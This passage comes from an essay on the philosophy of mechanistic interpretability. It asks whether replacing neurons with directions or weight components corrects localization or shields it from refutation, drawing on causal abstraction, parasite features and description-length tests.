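If A₁ and A₃ count as one part at two moments, A and B influence each other; otherwise, this is an ordinary sequence. In a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, A₁ and A₃ have the same weights, so it is natural to count them as one part. In a standard transformer, the layers have different weights, so a researcher would have to show that A₁ and A₃ do the same job. The Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers are a possible example. Whether they form an integrated system therefore depends partly on what researchers count as one part.

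A model gets real feedback through the text it produces, because it can write a result, read it and correct it. Mozer and colleagues nevertheless call written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. The seven cases mostly concern the next word, so they provide little evidence about this feedback loop. The closest evidence comes from the workspace experiments, where a model with part of its internal store removed did much better on math problems when it wrote out the steps.

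| Finding | If feedback is required | If organization has to shape what the parts do |
|---|---|---|
| Curve circuits | Complex localization | Complex localization |
| Backup heads | Complex localization | Partly integrated, in one direction |
| Layers that partly reverse the previous layer | Complex localization | Partly integrated, even in undamaged models |
| Copenhagen and Denmark features | Integrated only if copies in different layers count as one part | Possibly integrated |
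| Shared workspace | Not integrated within one run | Partly integrated, since the task affects what enters |
| A model reading its own text | Feedback is present | Largely unstudied |

The feedback criterion is clear, but it measures the design of the network as much as the progress of the research. The model with the sentiment neuron was recurrent, so the clearest example of direct localization comes from a network that had feedback. Transformers removed those loops, and newer designs are bringing them back. Tirosh and colleagues trained models that pass on the probabilities of many possible next fragments along with the chosen one. On a task of tracking 12 successive rearrangements, a two-layer model of this kind was always right, while a two-layer standard transformer did no better than chance. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a design in which every layer can reuse what deeper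 layers computed at the previous position. Researchers could find feedback in these models simply because engineers had built it in.

The broader criterion avoids this problem but can be too easy to meet, because almost any neuron's effect depends somewhat on what other neurons are doing. "Significantly involved" therefore has to exclude most ordinary dependence. But a system can be integrated even if each of its parts follows a fixed rule. An enzyme speeds up the same reaction wherever it is, and Bechtel and Richardson still count cell metabolism as an integrated system.

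If the third stage requires feedback, interpretability has not reached it. The field reached the second stage with the curve circuits in 2020 and has returned to that stage with each new kind of part. On the broader criterion, research on attention heads has partly reached the third stage, while most accounts based on directions or weights remain at the second. Under both criteria, the field as a whole has departed from the order of the stages, because researchers returned to labeling single units in 2023, after they had already described sequences. The incomplete third stage is weaker evidence against retracing than this departure, since fermentation research took about four decades to reach that stage and interpretability has had about fifteen years.

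## Whether changing the parts corrects localization or shields it from refutation

When researchers replace neurons with directions, or directions with pieces of the weights, they may be correcting a mistake or just refusing to accept a failure. A small example shows how much the choice of parts can matter. Suppose two quantities change at every step according to the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]:

new x = 2x + y

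new y = x + 2y

The values of x and y each depend on the other. The pair (x, y) goes from (1, 0) to (2, 1), (5, 4) and then (14, 13). Their sum goes from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, while their difference stays at 1. A researcher who took x and y as the parts would find that each influences the other half as strongly as it influences itself. If the parts are the sum and the difference, neither influences the other, because the sum always triples and the difference never changes, whatever the other's value.

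Whether this system decomposes therefore depends on which parts the researcher chooses, but some systems do not decompose under any choice. Under the rule new x = −y and new y = x, the pair (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). If the weights are real numbers, no two weighted sums of x and y evolve independently under this rule. The claim that separable parts exist can be refuted here because only weighted sums count as parts. If researchers may use any parts they like, it is much less clear what would refute the claim.

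### Why networks are harder

Suppose the first matrix is one layer of a network, followed by a ReLU that turns negative numbers into zero. With x = 3 and y = 1, the layer outputs 7 and 5, so the difference is still 2. With x = 1 and y = −1, the matrix gives 1 and −1, which also differ by 2, but the ReLU turns the −1 into 0 and the difference falls to 1. What happens to the difference now depends on the sum, so the two are no longer separate parts.

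A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it is easy to describe in terms of neurons and usually awkward to describe any other way. Directions may separate the features that neurons mix, but the directions then interact through the ReLU. Each layer also has its own weights, and a choice of directions that simplifies one layer may complicate the next.

Changing the parts can still help localization. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a task in which a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. In a network they built by hand, one neuron outputs how far the number for the first object exceeds the number for the second, and another outputs the reverse. Neither output alone is enough to tell whether the objects match, but the two outputs are equal only if they do. In a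 network trained on the same task, researchers found no group of neurons that recorded these comparisons, but they did find the comparisons after rotating the axes of a layer.

They tested this by running the network on two inputs and copying the value of the supposed part from one run into the other. If the part records whether the first pair matches, replacing "match" with "no match" should reverse the answer. When the network's answers after such swaps agree with an algorithm's, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

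### The charge that some parts always fit

Researchers can always propose another set of parts, so critics can object that the search cannot fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They allowed any reversible function, however complicated, to convert a layer's activations into new parts, and showed that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

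The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that no layer loses information about the input. It also assumes that every layer has some state that would produce any given output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Because each input leaves a distinct state, an unrestricted function can itself do the computation attributed to the parts. It can in effect identify the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer.

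Geiger and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. In one circuit for the matching task, one component compares the first pair, and another computes the final answer from all four objects. No component compares the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison agrees with the final answer, so a researcher can define a new variable from these two components and describe the circuit as comparing each pair. Under this description, setting the first comparison to "match" requires the researcher to overwrite one component and rebuild the other so that it depends only on the second pair. When intervening on one part requires rebuilding another, the parts probably belong more to the description than to the circuit.

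Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such functions can be learned. They used the Mary-and-John task and an algorithm whose one intermediate step records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear function, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer function gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Matches based on rotations followed the model's performance more closely as it improved.

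The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they did not solve the task, so the experiments extend the worry beyond the theorem's assumptions. But when the researchers tested the learned function on names it had not seen in training, it no longer matched the algorithm well. On the matching task, one algorithm stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear function, probably because that function was still too simple. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones.

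Limiting the parts to directions would keep the theorem from applying, but it could also exclude parts that networks use. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store each symbol's position in the size of a vector, which no fixed direction captures. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since a narrow definition of parts may miss the mechanism, while a broad one may let researchers find a mechanism anywhere.

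### Misleading parts along straight lines

Directions are also open to some doubt. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature that no competent model of English should have, one that makes the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender. A model with such a feature would write "the man is" but "the woman are".

Their method can join two unrelated directions. Suppose direction A is −1 for men and 1 for women, while direction B is −1 for singular verbs and 1 for plural ones. A sentence about a man has the values (−1, −1), and one about a woman has (1, −1). If we treat the diagonal between A and B as a single part and copy its value from the second sentence into the first, the result is (0, 0). The verb value has moved toward the plural, although it was the same in both sentences. Stretching the space can move the verb value further.

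The researchers found such a part in Pythia-1B using rotations plus a stretch in two dimensions, and it changed the model's verbs in sentences held out from training. They call it a parasite feature because it detects a property along one direction and changes the output along an unrelated one.

In a more plausible example, researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B does addition using a part that records whether to carry a one. The new method seemed to find this part, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence against the proposed part but not proof, because the model may have compensated for the removal, as attention heads sometimes do. Sutter and colleagues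 also found that the direction along which inputs separated was at right angles to the direction along which outputs changed. This was not true for ordinary subject-verb agreement.

### Several explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would pick out one explanation even in a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true but not both, or check separately for each input being true alone.

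The researchers first looked for smaller circuits within the network that gave the right answers by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". They found 45,543 interpretations consistent with the circuits' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every swap test. They found 159 successful assignments, including some for each algorithm.

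As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who study language models, which perform a huge number of tasks, but no one can extrapolate from four logic gates to a language model with much confidence.

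These counts depend on what the researchers accepted as an explanation. They allowed only logic gates, and a circuit passed if it gave the right answers with everything else removed. A network with spare neurons can contain many such circuits. Wang and colleagues' completeness test for the Mary-and-John circuit would probably reject some of them, because it compares the circuit with the model as further components are removed from both. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. But the 159 assignments had already passed a causal test, so stricter rules for circuits would not solve the whole problem.

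*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable of the algorithm. The ambiguity also arises outside artificial networks. According to *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012), different sequences of component capacities can each be sufficient for the same overall capacity.

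### Better parts, or the same parts in context

The history of science gives some support to researchers who change the parts in their explanations. Embden was right to replace the accepted intermediates of fermentation. This did not shield biochemistry from refutation, because his replacements were specific substances that other chemists could isolate and test.

The philosopher Daniel Burnston offers a different defense, which doesn't require new parts. In *Getting over Atomism*, he argues that critics of decomposition usually attack a needlessly strict version of it, which he calls atomism. Under atomism, researchers must be able to specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and the function must stay the same wherever the part is used. Burnston agrees that complex systems refute atomism, but he proposes a weaker standard, contextualism. Under this standard,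 a brain is decomposable if researchers can specify what each part does within a given context and if different parts vary in different ways as the context changes.

His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as processing motion. Later experiments found that activity there also predicts animals' judgments of depth, and that 94% of its cells respond selectively to both motion and depth, so researchers can't split the area into a motion part and a depth part. Burnston concludes that MT has several functions and that the context determines which one it performs. He also describes how the brain might select among them. A group of cells may fire equally often for light and dark stimuli but at different points in a background electrical rhythm, so other areas can tell the signals apart.

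Applied to networks, this defense suggests that researchers did not have to abandon polysemantic neurons as parts. A neuron that responds to cats and cars could have one function in pictures of cats and another in pictures of cars. But researchers can multiply contexts as easily as parts. If every input counts as its own context, they can almost always assign some function to every part, and the assignment predicts nothing about the next input. Burnston proposes finding out which changes of context alter a part's function and which don't. For instance, MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so researchers can rely on that function across a range of situations.

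Michael Silberstein and Tony Chemero think some systems fail to meet the weaker standard too. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, they argue that some explanations in neuroscience violate both localization and decomposition "on any non-trivial construal of these concepts". Burnston quotes them as saying that the properties of the whole network, and the way its activity unfolds over time, provide the explanation in such cases. Other philosophers give the example of a disease spreading through a population. Its speed can depend on the average number of links between two people and on how tightly people's contacts cluster, and an epidemiologist can explain that speed without assigning a task to anyone. A follow-up chapter attributes the failure of decomposition to context and to constraints from the whole system, and denies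 that it is an artifact of describing brains as networks.

Much of this disagreement is about whether contextual functions are a "non-trivial" decomposition. Burnston's argument is more convincing in cases like MT, where a researcher can predict which information the area will carry. His examples don't show that every complex system works this way, and he doesn't claim they do. But Silberstein and Chemero can't rest their position on complexity alone. They need cases in which researchers gain nothing by distinguishing the contributions of the parts, even within one context. The backup heads in GPT-2 are not such a case, because researchers had to study single heads to explain how the backup heads compensate.

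### Whether one decomposition has to be the true one

The charge that changing the parts shields localization from refutation assumes that a network has one correct set of parts, which researchers keep failing to find. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject this assumption, which they call the "One True Decomposition". A biologist can study an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On their view, an autoencoder that splits one feature into three isn't necessarily wrong, because coarse and fine descriptions may serve different purposes.

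This is a good answer to feature splitting when the finer features fit inside the coarse one, as districts fit inside a city. It is weaker when two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, learn different features, because those features are not at different levels and the researchers had the same purpose both times. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply, so they kept the behavior to be explained and the type of simplification fixed to make sure their rival explanations would really conflict.

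Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept several explanations if each predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Two equally useful sets of parts may be fine for an engineer who wants to control a model, but they are a problem for someone who says that the model itself uses one of them. Accepting several explanations lowers the standard for a new set of parts, but the new set still has to do better than the old one at something.

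### Tests for a change of parts

These arguments suggest five tests. None is sufficient, since each has a known way of going wrong.

A good replacement should lead to new predictions. Geiger and colleagues accept that even the contrived descriptions are implementations in a minimal sense, because they let a researcher control the network. But they argue that not all of these descriptions explain much, because an explanation should also help researchers predict what a system will do on unfamiliar inputs or after more training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the general method, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Researchers who had located a model's steps for checking whether a price lies between two numbers could better predict its answers when the prices were in another currency. Testing on new examples of the same kind is too easy, since the false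 gender feature also worked on sentences held out from training. The carry feature failed only when the researchers tried a different intervention, which was to remove it.

Independent methods should agree on the parts. For example, the images that activated the curve detectors, the weights leading into them and the hand-built copy all supported the view that they detect curves. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption. Two methods that both look for directions could both treat the same two unrelated things as one part.

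The method should also find no algorithm in random networks. If it finds one in a network that can't perform the task, finding it in a trained network is not evidence that training put it there. This control can still miss parasite features, because they may depend on a direction that a trained model uses for something else.

The new parts should give a shorter total description. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adapt a principle from statistics that prefers the theory with the shortest complete account of the data:

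total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model

The first term measures complexity, and the second measures how unfaithful the explanation is. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a limit on the error and then looking for the simplest explanation within that limit. The explanation has to include how to find the parts. For the matrix at the start of this section, that adds little complexity, because "the sum" and "the difference" are short descriptions. The eight-layer function that matched an algorithm to random language models would add far more, so this test can expose a function that itself performs the computation attributed to the parts.

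The test has two weaknesses. An explanation's length depends on the language it is written in and on what its reader already knows. The test may also fail to decide between explanations of similar length. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, and they ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

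Finally, the parts' functions should stay the same across contexts or change in ways researchers can state in advance. This is Burnston's standard, modified to guard against contexts that contain only one input.

### From neurons to directions to weights

| Test | Neurons to directions | Directions to weights |
|---|---|---|
| New predictions | Swapping Texas features for California ones changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" | Weight components coped with errors from earlier layers far better than transcoders did, but searches for damaging removals broke the account |
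| Agreement between methods | Separate autoencoder runs often found different features | Separate runs found different components |
| Failure on random networks | Automatic descriptions often scored about as well on random networks | A comparison with random networks is still needed |
| Shorter total description | Few features are active at once, but the full list can run to millions | Few components matter at once, and the number in use levels off |
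| Stable functions | Some features change roles, such as those for 4 + 5 | Some components matter only after certain words |

The move from neurons to directions began as a correction that explained why neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers then made predictions that could have failed about particular directions, such as the effect of swapping Texas for California. The successful predictions are evidence that some directions are parts of the model, but not that any list of those parts is complete. One attribution-graph case study has also been repeated with ordinary neurons, which suggests that directions are not always an improvement.

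Some of the arguments made along the way do seem to shield localization from refutation. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would find the ideal features, which no result from a finite autoencoder could contradict. The slightly circular definition of a feature in the toy-model research has the same fault. The response to absorption was better, because Chanin and colleagues supplied a first-letter test that later designs could fail.

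The case for moving from directions to weights is that transcoders can match a layer's output without computing it in the same way. A prediction based on this objection was confirmed when transcoders trained on the model's own activations performed poorly in the presence of one another's errors. This is good evidence of a fault in the older parts, but weaker evidence for the particular new ones, since another run would have produced different components.

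It is also uncertain whether the decomposition gives a shorter description. A table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. Each subcomponent consists of two lists of 1,000 numbers, so 500 subcomponents take as many numbers as the table. With more than 500, the decomposition is a longer description of the weights, and any saving has to come from using few subcomponents on each input or from short, accurate accounts of what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues have shown that few subcomponents matter at a time, with some loss of accuracy, but they have short accounts of only some of them.
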